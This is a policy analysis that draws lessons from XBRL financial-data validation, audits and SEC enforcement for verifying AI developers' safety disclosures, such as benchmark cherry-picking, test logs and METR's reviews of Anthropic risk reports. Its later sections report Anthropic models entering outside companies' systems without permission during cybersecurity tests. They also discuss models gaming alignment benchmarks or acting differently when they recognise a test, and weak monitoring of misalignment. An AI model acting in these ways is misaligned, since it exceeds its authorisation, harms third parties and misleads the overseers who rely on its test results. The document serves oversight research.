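Inline XBRL made tagging errors more serious. When companies filed their tags in a separate attachment, EDGAR removed an attachment that had an XBRL error and accepted the rest of the filing, and the company had to file a corrected version later. Now that the tags are inside the main document, such an error suspends the whole filing, as SEC staff explain. The SEC acknowledged that this could increase the burden on some companies, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Inline XBRL* (2018). An error found on the last day could make a company miss its deadline, so companies have good reason to submit a test filing first.

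If a filing triggers only a warning, EDGAR still accepts it, and SEC staff encourage the company to fix the problem in later filings. Meanwhile, the wrong figure stays in the public data.

When the SEC adopted Inline XBRL in 2018, several commenters asked it to build the Data Quality Committee's rules into EDGAR. In the Federal Register (2018), the SEC declined to add validation requirements at that time and noted that companies and their software vendors could run such rules voluntarily. But on 1 October 2018 EDGAR began warning filers about some of the problems those rules cover, including certain wrongly negative values and retired concepts, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updates to EDGAR System Including New Validation Rules* (2018).

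FASB started reviewing the committee's rules in 2020 and now publishes a selection of them every year, according to Pryde (2024). EDGAR warns any company whose filing breaks one of the selected rules. XBRL US reported that by March 2025 the selection contained 60 rules, while the committee had 148 in force.

The SEC has also turned some warnings into rejections. Since 16 March 2026, EDGAR has generally suspended filings with incorrect or incomplete filing-fee data, according to the SEC's *Adoption of Updated EDGAR Filer Manual* (2026).

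### What the 64% fall in errors shows

The Data Quality Committee's first rules took effect on 1 January 2016. They covered wrongly negative values, incorrect dates and figures that conflicted with each other. Filings in the first quarter of 2016 contained 64% fewer of these errors than filings in the same quarter of 2015, according to XBRL US (2016). The errors fell by 70% for the largest companies and 60% for smaller ones.

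This comparison has no control group, so it can't show how many errors would have disappeared anyway. Companies were getting better at basic tagging during those years. The blog post *Assault on Poor Financial Hygiene in XBRL-based Financial Statements* (2024) also reports improvement in a separate series of measurements from 2013 to 2018. In the last one, about 90% of reports had no mistakes in the basic relations between figures.

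A gradual trend probably doesn't explain the whole drop, however. In a later article, XBRL US compared the number of wrongly negative values in the first quarter of each year from 2014 to 2017. The number was high in the first two years and much lower in the last two. This sudden change suggests that the rules had an effect, or that something else happened at about the same time.

A few software vendors may have made most of the difference. The committee's funders include companies that sell filing software or prepare filings, such as Workiva and Merrill. If a vendor builds a rule into its product, hundreds of clients may stop making a mistake without knowing the rule exists. This would still be a success for the rules, but it would be weak evidence that companies had become more careful.

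The 64% also doesn't apply to data that the rules left out. In early 2017 the committee added concepts to its list of those that should never be negative, and the number of errors rose for three quarters. Companies were evidently still making mistakes with the newly added concepts. Even for data the rules covered, fewer flagged errors don't prove that the figures became correct. A filer can avoid a flag by deleting the minus sign from a number that is wrong for another reason, or by moving the number to a custom tag that the rule doesn't test.

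By the committee's own counts, errors were still falling in mid-2024. EDGAR's warnings may have helped, since XBRL US found that errors fell for rules that had joined FASB's selection. Only one of the five rules with the most errors in 2024 was in the selection by March 2025. The higher error rate among foreign companies fits this pattern, since EDGAR didn't run the committee's rules for international accounting standards.

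This suggests that a warning from the regulator works better than a free, optional tool. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies have already had time to learn to avoid a mistake by the time EDGAR starts to warn about it. Deloitte's *FASB Releases Proposed 2026 DQC Rules Taxonomy* (2025) notes that FASB considers only rules that have been available for more than a year.

### Bank reports that can't be sent with errors

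Every quarter, US banks send regulators a statement of their finances known as the Call Report. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency share the data. In 2005 about 8,200 banks had to file the report, and banks and regulators used a fixed list of about 2,600 items to report and process the data.

Under the old system, banks submitted their reports electronically, and the agencies checked them afterwards and contacted banks about anything that looked wrong. The new system began receiving reports on 1 October 2005. The agencies published their checks as XBRL formulas, which vendors loaded into the banks' software. The software would not send a report that failed the checks. If a figure was unusual but correct, the bank could attach an explanation.

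The figures below come from *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006), by the agencies' joint council (the FFIEC), and from the FDIC, as quoted in American Banker's *FDIC Says XBRL-Only Format Is Good Fit for Call Reports*.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reports whose arithmetic was right on arrival | 70% | 100% |
| Reports that were "clean" on arrival | 66% | 95% |
| Reports that were "clean" four weeks after the quarter ended | 60% | 90% |
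| Problem reports | 3,300 | 820 |

The sums are correct in 100% of the reports received because the software won't send a report with a wrong sum, but the figures being added may still be wrong.

The rise from 66% to 95% partly reflects a change in what counted as clean. Banks couldn't attach explanations under the old system, so a bank whose assets had doubled because it bought a competitor would have had to explain this by phone. Under the new system, the bank could file the same report with an explanation attached, and it could count as clean.

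The FDIC's four-week figures make a fairer comparison, because they allow for the time staff had under the old system to get explanations by phone. The share of clean reports, meaning those fully reviewed, with correct arithmetic and an explanation for anything unusual, still rose from 60% to 90%. These figures cover only one quarter under each system, and they come from agencies that had reason to present their new system as a success, but the improvement is large. The FDIC could also give each analyst at least 10% more banks, which saved more than $500,000 a year, according to the Federal Enterprise Architecture Program Management Office's *Transforming Data Collection with Enterprise Architecture*.

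Company filings use XBRL too, so the format alone can't explain why bank reports did so much better. Several other differences probably matter more:

- Banks must fix a wrong sum before they can file, while EDGAR often accepts a company's wrong figure with a warning.
- Banks choose from a fixed list, so they can't create a custom tag that the checks would miss.
- A bank enters its figures directly into the report. A company has to match its tags to a document written for people, which adds another chance to make a mistake.
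- Banks had been filing electronically since 1998, and their regulators already had detailed definitions for each item.

Mary West of the Federal Reserve said in Route Fifty's *Take it to the bank* (2006) that the agencies had also changed their business rules to make the data easier to check, and that XBRL had helped too. Since everything changed at once, the figures don't show how much each change contributed. But the requirement to pass the checks before filing is enough to explain the perfect arithmetic, and it would work with any data format that software can read.

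AI regulators could copy this for the core of a disclosure, such as dates, model versions and test scores. It wouldn't suit a whole safety framework, which has too much prose, or a new kind of test that isn't on the list yet. A long fixed list is also expensive to fill in, and the three agencies have since asked how to reduce the burden of the Call Report.

### Ten rules for AI disclosures

These rules adapt the five layers to AI. "Reject" means the developer can't file until it fixes the problem, and "ask" means it can file if it gives a reason.

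| Layer | Rule | If a record breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every score has a unit and a possible value, such as 0 to 100 for per cent | Reject |
| Required fields | Every result has the model version, test version, effort setting and number of attempts, or the code "not recorded" | Reject |
| Required fields | A capability threshold marked "reached" has a safeguard entry | Reject |
| Arithmetic | The score equals tasks passed divided by tasks attempted | Reject |
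| Arithmetic | The confidence interval, if there is one, contains the score | Reject |
| Plausibility | The test date is no later than the report's publication date | Reject |
| Plausibility | The company didn't discover an incident before it began | Reject |
| Plausibility | The score is within 10 percentage points of the previous model's score on the same test | Ask |
| Earlier filings | A score for the same model, test and settings hasn't changed since the last filing | Ask |
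| Earlier filings | Every commitment in the last filing is still there, or has a withdrawal date | Ask |

The safeguard rule needs a "none in place" option. Without it, a developer that has reached a threshold but has no safeguard ready could file only by inventing a safeguard or changing the threshold's status.

Suppose a developer publishes an updated report on 1 June 2027. The record below has four faults. All its other required fields are complete, and no score differs from the previous model's by more than 10 points.

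| Item | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity test | 82 of 200 tasks, 41%, tested on 14 June 2027 | **Reject:** the test date is after publication |
| Hacking threshold | "Reached", with no safeguard entry | **Reject:** the safeguard is missing |
| Programming test | 114 of 200 tasks, 57%; the last filing gave 52% for the same model and settings | **Ask:** the score changed without a reason |
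| Biology test | 95 of 250 tasks, 38%, tested on 12 May 2027 | **Pass** |

The biology score is false. The model passed 120 of the 250 tasks, or 48%, but somebody at the developer entered 95. No rule catches this, because 95 ÷ 250 matches the reported 38%, the date is possible, and the record has every required field.

The plausibility check even favours the false score. If the previous model scored 35%, the false score is only 3 points higher and passes, but the true score is 13 points higher, so an honest developer would have had to explain it. Accurate but unusual results therefore take slightly more work to report than false ones that look normal. This is one reason to keep the required explanation short and not treat the request for it as an accusation.

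The software can't confirm that the fixes to the other three items are accurate either. The developer might change 14 June to 14 May because that was the real date, or because it is the quickest way to make the message disappear.

### Who should write the rules

Most of these rules follow from the definitions of the terms, so the body that maintains the shared vocabulary is a natural choice to write them. It should include people who use the data. The Data Quality Committee includes securities analysts as well as companies and filing agents, and it chooses its rules partly based on the problems users run into. Its funding from software vendors is useful because they can build the rules into their products. In AI, though, the largest developers might pay for most of the work and have the most to lose from a strict rule, so the regulator should decide which rules can block a filing.

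The committee publishes every proposed rule for comment. From 1 December 2026 to 15 January 2027 it is consulting on eight new checks, and XBRL US asks critics to include examples from real filings. A rule usually takes effect 60 to 90 days after it is approved. Pryde says an error flagged before then doesn't necessarily mean the filing has a defect, and should be used only as feedback on the rule.

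Filers also need to run exactly the same checks as the regulator. Companies could get different results from the SEC's checks and XBRL US's version of the same rules until the SEC corrected this in its 2025 taxonomy. The SEC also provides the program that EDGAR uses for free, with its source code, as its *XBRL Validation and Rendering* explains. An AI regulator could do the same, so that developers could build the checks into the software that produces their test results.

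### Testing rules and handling false alarms

A rule that sounds obvious may be wrong. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 did worse on some programming tasks at its highest effort setting, so a rule that a model's score should never fall when its effort setting goes up would have wrongly flagged its results.

The Data Quality Committee can find such exceptions by running a new rule on thousands of old filings. An AI regulator would have far fewer filings, but it could convert published model cards into records and see which correct results the rules flag. It could also plant errors in copies of those records and count how many the rules catch. Even then, a rule that worked for all earlier models may fail on a new kind of model, so each rule should start as a warning and become a reason for rejection only after at least a year of use.

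Even an accurate rule can produce many false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose developers file 2,000 test results, of which 20 are wrong. A rule that catches 90% of wrong results and mistakenly flags 1% of correct ones would produce:

- Real errors flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- Correct results flagged: 0.01 × 1,980 ≈ 20

More than half of the alarms would be false, and developers who see false alarms often enough will stop reading the messages. Only rules with no legitimate exceptions, such as the one about test dates, should block a filing. For the rest, asking for a reason is better than showing a warning, because the developer has to look at the figure before answering. The regulator can then count how often the answers show that the figure was right, and change or drop rules that mostly flag correct figures.

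The system should treat incident reports more leniently, because rejecting a form could use up several of the 72 hours that New York allows for reporting. It should accept an incomplete report immediately, list what is missing and set a date for the rest. Officials can do more with a report that lacks a model version than with one delayed by an empty field.

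## Checking that a well-formed disclosure is true

The false biology score in the last example passed every automatic check because the disclosure's entries agreed with one another. Someone would have had to check the original test results to find the mistake. Company accounts have the same weakness, so the law makes public companies hire auditors, who compare the figures with contracts, invoices and bank records. Most AI disclosures get no such check, and the methods that could provide one differ a lot in what they can prove.

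### What auditors check in the United States and the EU

A US company's auditor gives an opinion on the financial statements but doesn't have to examine the tags. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual report, but the SEC's certification rule exempts the tag data. If a tag has the wrong scale, software reads a different figure from the audited one on the page, one that neither the auditor nor the executives had to vouch for.

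In the EU, listed companies publish their accounts in the European Single Electronic Format (ESEF), which uses Inline XBRL. According to the committee of European audit regulators (CEAOB, 2019), auditors must state whether the accounts give a "true and fair view" and, separately, whether they comply with the ESEF rules. The ESEF opinion mostly covers validity and faithfulness, while the "true and fair" opinion covers truth.

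*CEAOB Issues Audit Guidelines for XBRL-based Financial Reports* (2019) lists errors that auditors should look for, including tags that don't match the readable text and figures with the wrong year, currency, sign or scale. Under the revised guidelines, auditors also check whether the company chose suitable concepts from the taxonomy and created custom tags only where necessary, according to XBRL International. Auditors probably add most here, because software rarely detects a wrong concept. But CEAOB (2021) revised the guidelines because no auditing standard for ESEF applied across all of Europe, so auditors may differ in how thoroughly they check.

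There is little evidence that these audits reduce tagging errors. Zvekan still found unanchored custom tags in European filings, though the audit duty may not have covered all of them. The EU introduced tagging and the duty to audit it at about the same time, so there are no earlier, unaudited EU tags for comparison. The UK requires similar tagging but no audit of the tags, so the best available test would probably be to run the same checks on British and EU filings.

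An AI regulator could copy the EU's separation of the two opinions, although this is an inference from accounting. A label such as "independently verified" could mean that someone compared the data file with the model card, or checked the scores against the developer's test records. Many readers would assume the second, harder check.

### Do machine readers make companies more honest?

Tagging could discourage manipulation even if nobody audits the tags, because it makes a company's figures easy to compare with its competitors'. Kim, Kim and Lim tested this idea in *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (2019) by comparing US companies' accounts before and after they began tagging.

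Profit depends partly on estimates. If a company expects customers to leave $10 million of bills unpaid and then cuts that estimate to $4 million, its profit rises by $6 million. Outsiders can't tell whether such a change is honest. Researchers predict how much a company's profit should differ from its cash flow, and treat the unexplained part as a sign of manipulation. Kim and colleagues found that the unexplained part shrank after companies adopted XBRL, and shrank more at companies that used standard tags instead of custom ones.

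The result fits the idea that comparable data restrains managers, but the measure is indirect. An unusual estimate can be honest, and a manager who fears detection can raise profit in ways the measure misses, such as postponing research spending. Companies also started tagging during the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, which affected their profits regardless of tagging.

Tagging also seems to increase how much companies disclose. The SEC phased in detailed tagging of footnotes, so *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) could compare companies that had started tagging with similar ones that had not. Those that had started put more numbers in their footnotes, though the extra numbers could be true or false.

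In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that companies that expected more programs to download their filings made those filings easier for software to process. They estimated machine downloads from the SEC's download logs. The association was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads went with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability.

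Companies also changed their wording. In 2011 two finance researchers published a list of words that sound negative in financial reports, and investors' software began to use it. Afterwards, companies whose reports were often read by software used fewer of the listed words, relative to negative words on an older, general-purpose list. Avoiding a word doesn't change the underlying news, so these companies were apparently writing for the software.

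AI developers would probably respond in similar ways if they knew which fields a regulator or newspaper would rank. They might take more care with those fields and supply more of them, but they would also have a reason to improve the ranked number by any means available. Unlike companies filing financial reports, they can train a model on tasks that resemble the test. A related problem arises with alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game these benchmarks.

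One response is to keep some of a test's tasks private, as the Remote Labor Index does. Another is to compare ranked scores with results on a new test that developers could not have prepared for. Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its own assessment.

### Ten honest runs, one published score

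A developer can mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose it runs a model ten times on the same 200 programming tasks, following the test's rules each time. The model passes 73, 75, 76, 78, 79, 80, 81, 83, 84 and 91 tasks. The average is 80 tasks, or 40%. The developer publishes only the best result, 91 tasks, or 45.5%.

Every field in the record is accurate. The model passed 91 of 200 tasks (45.5%) on the date and at the effort setting given, with one attempt per task. The arithmetic is right, and the confidence interval contains the score. But if a competitor's better model averages 43%, and the competitor publishes its only run at that score, the better model will rank lower.

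The size of the advantage depends on how many runs the developer can choose from. If the model has an independent 40% chance of passing each task, its scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The expected best score is then roughly:

| Number of runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 42.0% |
| 10 | 45.3% |
| 100 | 48.7% |

The actual gains from chance are usually smaller, because a model passes some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so its scores vary less. But a developer can also choose among several model versions, effort settings or agent programs, and these can change a score much more than chance does.

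Companies have less room to do this in their financial reports. They can choose favourable estimates, but they can't repeat a financial year and report the best result. An AI record therefore needs a field that financial reports don't, giving the number of complete runs, including abandoned ones, and how the developer chose which to publish. It should also give the average result across runs.

A developer could still enter "1", and automatic checks wouldn't detect it. Registering tests in advance would make this harder, as it does in medical research. The developer would tell the regulator which test and settings it planned to use and how many runs it planned to do, so the regulator could see if a result was missing. Registration wouldn't suit developers' everyday informal tests, but it could work for tests that decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold.

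### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off by a named officer | Who accepted responsibility for a statement | Anything the officer didn't know |
| Retained test logs | How many runs there were, and whether the answers justify the score | Tests that nobody logged, or that a search overlooks |
| Rerunning the test | Whether someone else gets a similar result | What the developer did the first time |
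| Outside evaluators with privileged access | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Whatever the developer doesn't show them |
| Whistleblowers | Whether staff know of something the report leaves out | Problems that nobody inside has noticed |

A sign-off takes the least work of these checks, and its value depends on the wording. For the score of 45.5%, an officer could honestly sign "this record is accurate" but not "these are all the complete runs we made of this test", which the officer would have to ask the staff about before signing. A sign-off helps only if signing a false statement has consequences, because the signature is not evidence that the statement is true.

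Retained logs let someone check again after the developer has made a mistake. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered outside companies' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

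Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The July disclosure had left out one of the four, although nothing suggests it was dishonest. Anthropic could correct it because the logs still existed and because it had agreed to show some of them to an outsider. Since Claude was judging the behaviour of Claude models in the second search, it would also be worth having people read a random sample of the transcripts, including ones the first scan didn't flag.

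A regulator can use logs without reading them all. Suppose a developer publishes 200 test results, ten of which are the best of several runs. If the regulator picks 30 results at random and asks for their complete logs, it has about an 81% chance of picking at least one of the ten. This works only if the developer can't delete the logs of the other runs, so the testing software should number every run and keep the numbers even for runs that fail.

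Rerunning a test needs less cooperation, at least for a public model, but two honest testers will rarely get the same score. Suppose a developer reports 41% on 200 tasks and an outsider gets 37% on 200 different tasks from the same test. The margin of error for the difference is about 10 points, so the results don't conflict. Before anyone reruns the test, a regulator should decide how large a gap needs an explanation.

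Showing that a model can do something is also easier than showing that it can't. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. METR based its view that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

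Outsiders who test a public product may also learn little about the safeguards a developer uses internally. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to block help with building biological weapons. But from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the company's August risk report. A field that listed the filters as "in place since May 2025" could have been correct for customers but wrong for those conversations. To notice the error, someone would have had to check where the filters were running.

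### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for an overall conclusion about how dangerous its models are. Evaluators with access to unpublished evidence can check both the argument and its numbers, and METR has reviewed several of the reports this way.

Even a small survey can contain an error that matters. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This is the confusion between a zero and an empty field, in a report written by people for people. METR also criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in the original report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence,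 including its own tests.

The August report covered the period to 15 July and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

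A data field for the level of risk would contain "low" for both Anthropic and METR, so software would record that they agreed, even though their reasons have different implications for the next model. Good safeguards may still work on a more capable model, but a conclusion that depends on limited abilities no longer holds once those abilities improve. A record of an outside review should therefore include the rating, the main reason for it, and what would change it.

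METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and after reading them it thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This doesn't show that Anthropic left them out to look better, since companies can have security reasons for withholding details of how monitoring fails. But as with publishing only the best of ten runs, each public statement can be accurate while the published evidence as a whole gives too favourable a picture.

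The wording of an estimate can do the same. In the August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought it more likely to be too high than too low, and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

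Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public statement was consistent with that indicator. But Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of AI progress as part of a danger threshold, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A field for the estimate and its range would have been more informative than a statement that the estimate was below 2.

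### More access, less public evidence

An evaluator's findings also depend on what it was allowed to see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR made minor changes to it after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

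But Anthropic can still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, out of concern that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how it reached them. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert with the same data might have disagreed with METR.

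Evaluators can have extensive access and still publish with little redaction. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text says so. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. An evaluator who has read the missing passages can at least say whether they would change a reader's mind.

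Regulators could make that statement compulsory. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the November assessment, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. A structured record of any outside review could have fields for redactions and their effect on the findings, the material the evaluator saw, and the models and dates the review covered. Readers could then tell a light review of one document from months of work inside a company, even if both reached the same conclusion.

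### Who evaluates the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that many METR staff would fail the strict independence rules that accountants have to follow. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

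METR's criticisms of Anthropic show that these ties haven't stopped it from criticizing the company, but they can't show what an evaluator with no ties would have found. Financial auditors also have a conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them, but a regulator sets their rules and inspects their work. Anthropic will soon have experience of both systems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that by late October 2026 the company had filed to sell shares to the public, and the accounts in that filing need an auditor who meets the SEC's independence rules. The states that have begun to regulate AI auditors will have to decide how many of those rules to copy. Copying all of them immediately might exclude many of the few people who know enough to do the work.

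Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible. If evaluators explain what they relied on and how they analysed it, other scientists can identify careless or overly friendly ones. Companies can also learn from one another's safety practices. Cotra concedes that this has limits, since the report on the Hugging Face break-in described the methods but did not include the prompts or code. Publishing evidence also conflicts with developers' wish to protect trade secrets, as the November redactions show.

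Cotra also questions whether AI is ready for auditing, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than verify existing claims. The lack of settled methods is a serious problem for any scheme that borrows from accounting, where auditors check accounts against existing standards. Precise fields would make some claims easier to check, such as how many times a developer ran a test. But they wouldn't help with a risk that nobody knows how to measure, and an auditor's approval of a field describing such a risk could give readers false confidence.

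### What staff can reveal

Every other check depends to some extent on what the developer chooses to record or show, but employees who ran a test ten times know that, even if the developer doesn't disclose it. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the authorities. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

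A regulator can't take a lack of tips as evidence that disclosures are true, because staff may be loyal, afraid or unaware of a problem. A tip may also be mistaken, or come from someone who saw only part of the work. Structured records would make tips easier to check. If an employee says that a published score was the best of ten runs, an official could look up the test by its identifier, read how many runs the developer declared and ask for the log of each one.

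## Enforcing accuracy and getting errors corrected

If the regulator finds nine runs in the log that the developer never declared, it has to decide whether to punish the developer, order a correction, or both. The SEC has faced similar decisions about tags since 2009. It chose to start gently and has relied mostly on guidance and letters since.

### How the SEC protected beginners

When the SEC required companies to tag their financial data, it limited their liability for mistakes through a temporary rule, Rule 406T. The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) gave each company 24 months of protection, starting when it first had to submit tags, and ended all protection on 31 October 2014. During that time, the anti-fraud provisions didn't apply to a wrong tag if the company had tried in good faith to get it right and corrected it promptly after learning of the mistake.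 The rule also shielded tags from several provisions that let investors sue over false statements in company filings.

The SEC defined "promptly" as "as soon as reasonably practicable". It automatically accepted any correction made within 24 hours or by 9:30 a.m. on the next business day, whichever was later. A company that noticed a wrong scale at 3 p.m. on a Friday had until 9:30 a.m. on Monday. A slower correction could qualify if the circumstances justified it, but a company that found a mistake and did not correct it lost its protection.

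In its first draft, the SEC required a "good faith and reasonable attempt" to comply. It then dropped "reasonable" to avoid lawsuits over whether a company had tried hard enough, and it interpreted good faith as not having the state of mind needed for fraud. A careless company could therefore keep its protection as long as it fixed its errors quickly.

The SEC expected companies and their suppliers to improve with practice. It also expected investors to find errors with cheap software, which would give companies another reason to be careful. Some commenters wanted no liability at all at first. One argued that companies had little reason to falsify tags, because anyone could compare them with the printed accounts. That is a fair argument about tags that differ from the accounts, but it doesn't address figures that are false in both.

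For the largest companies, the protection covered about a year of tagging the main statements and about another year of tagging every amount in the footnotes. Smaller companies began tagging later, and their protection ended later. By the time companies filed their annual reports for 2013, nearly all tagged data carried the same liability as the printed accounts, according to Bolton, Naumann and Kolber (2013), in *XBRL — Past, present, and future*.

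### Missing files had an automatic cost

The SEC was stricter with companies that submitted no tags. A company that missed the deadline couldn't use Forms S-3, F-3 or S-8, the short forms for registering new securities, until it supplied the data. Its shareholders also couldn't use a rule that makes some shares easier to resell. A company with unexpected technical trouble got up to six extra business days.

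Some commenters called this penalty unduly harsh, since investors could already read the same figures in the human-readable filing. But the SEC could apply it without investigating or going to court, because anyone could see that the file was missing. The penalty also ended as soon as the company complied, so a company that had missed the deadline still had a reason to file.

A file full of wrong tags could satisfy the requirement as long as EDGAR accepted it. Bolton and colleagues also reported in 2013 that SEC staff reviewing the files typically looked for significant omissions and did not try to make sure that the tags were accurate.

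### No known fine for a bad tag

No SEC enforcement action is known to have rested on tagging errors alone. The clearest evidence comes from Mike Willis, an SEC official, who said in answer to a question after an April 2020 webinar that the SEC "has not imposed fines due to XBRL errors or omissions" (XBRL US, 2020). Willis was speaking personally, and his answer doesn't cover later years.

Later evidence is less direct but supports the same conclusion. CFA Institute's *For The EU* (June 2021) complained that US companies faced no real consequences for poor data, and urged the EU not to repeat the mistake. In September 2023 the SEC published its *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Their XBRL Disclosures*, which gives examples of comments companies might receive. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Sample Letter to Companies on XBRL Disclosures*, the faults include conflicting share counts, missing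 tags, needless custom tags and tags that change between periods. Radical Compliance's *SEC Nudges Companies on XBRL Quality* (2023) called the letter about as tepid a warning as the SEC can deliver.

The SEC's *Commission Staff Issue a Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2023) explains that SEC staff report to Congress on enforcement actions that resulted from using machine-readable data. But using tagged data to spot misconduct is different from bringing a case against a company for tagging badly.

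The staff's usual tools are public guidance, conversations with companies and their software vendors, and comment letters, which ask a company to explain or change something in a filing. The SEC later publishes the correspondence, so other companies can learn from it. In 2021, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw urged the staff to use public letters about tagging as much as possible.

Even a letter from the SEC may not get the original filing corrected. XBRL International's *Data-quality corner* (2023) describes a January 2022 letter to SmartMetric, a small company that had failed to use Inline XBRL. The SEC told it to include the tags in future filings. A general reminder may achieve even less. In 2014 the SEC wrote to companies that were not declaring which of their figures added up to which totals. Six years later, a participant in the webinar said there had been no material improvement.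 Willis didn't dispute this but said staff had concentrated on errors that stop people from using the data, such as untagged footnotes.

### Did the gentle start work?

Trevor Harris and Suzanne Morsfield of Columbia Business School were early supporters of tagging, but by 2012 they thought errors were driving away its intended users. For *An Evaluation of the Current State and Future of XBRL*, they held a discussion with companies, analysts, technologists and regulators, and surveyed 25 analysts and investors. Fewer than 10% used the tagged data, according to *CFO*, and people who tried it tended to find so many errors that they went back to their old data suppliers. With only 25 respondents, the survey is weak evidence about investors in general, though the complaints fit the error counts of the time.

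According to Compliance Week, Harris and Morsfield suggested more oversight, a compulsory audit, or a requirement that companies fix the errors XBRL US reported to them. The last would have been the cheapest, because XBRL US was already looking for errors.

The case for leniency was that companies needed time to learn. David Blaszkowsky, who ran the SEC's tagging programme, told CFO in 2010 that "it's not about rapping knuckles" and that the SEC wanted to help companies get their tags right. The SEC and XBRL US both said at the time that companies in their second year were doing well at fixing problems from their first. But in FedScoop's *Data Transparency Coalition slams congressional effort*, Hudson Hollister, a former SEC attorney who led a group campaigning for open data, blamed the remaining errors on the SEC's failure to enforce data quality.

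The dates suggest that both sides were partly right. Wrongly negative values were still common in early 2015, when nearly all companies were already fully liable for their annual reports, and dropped only after XBRL US released its free validation rules. Better checks probably reduced these errors more than liability did, though XBRL US's count doesn't go back far enough to show whether errors fell a little when the protection ended. A two-year grace period was reasonable for a new and difficult task, but companies still had little to fear once it was over, which was the bigger problem.

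### Tags made it easier for the SEC to ask questions

Even without fines, structured data can strengthen a regulator by making reports easier to read. Xu (2024), in *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?*, tested this using the move to Inline XBRL. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $700 million had to switch for periods ending on or after 15 June 2019. Smaller companies had another year or two, so they could serve as a comparison.

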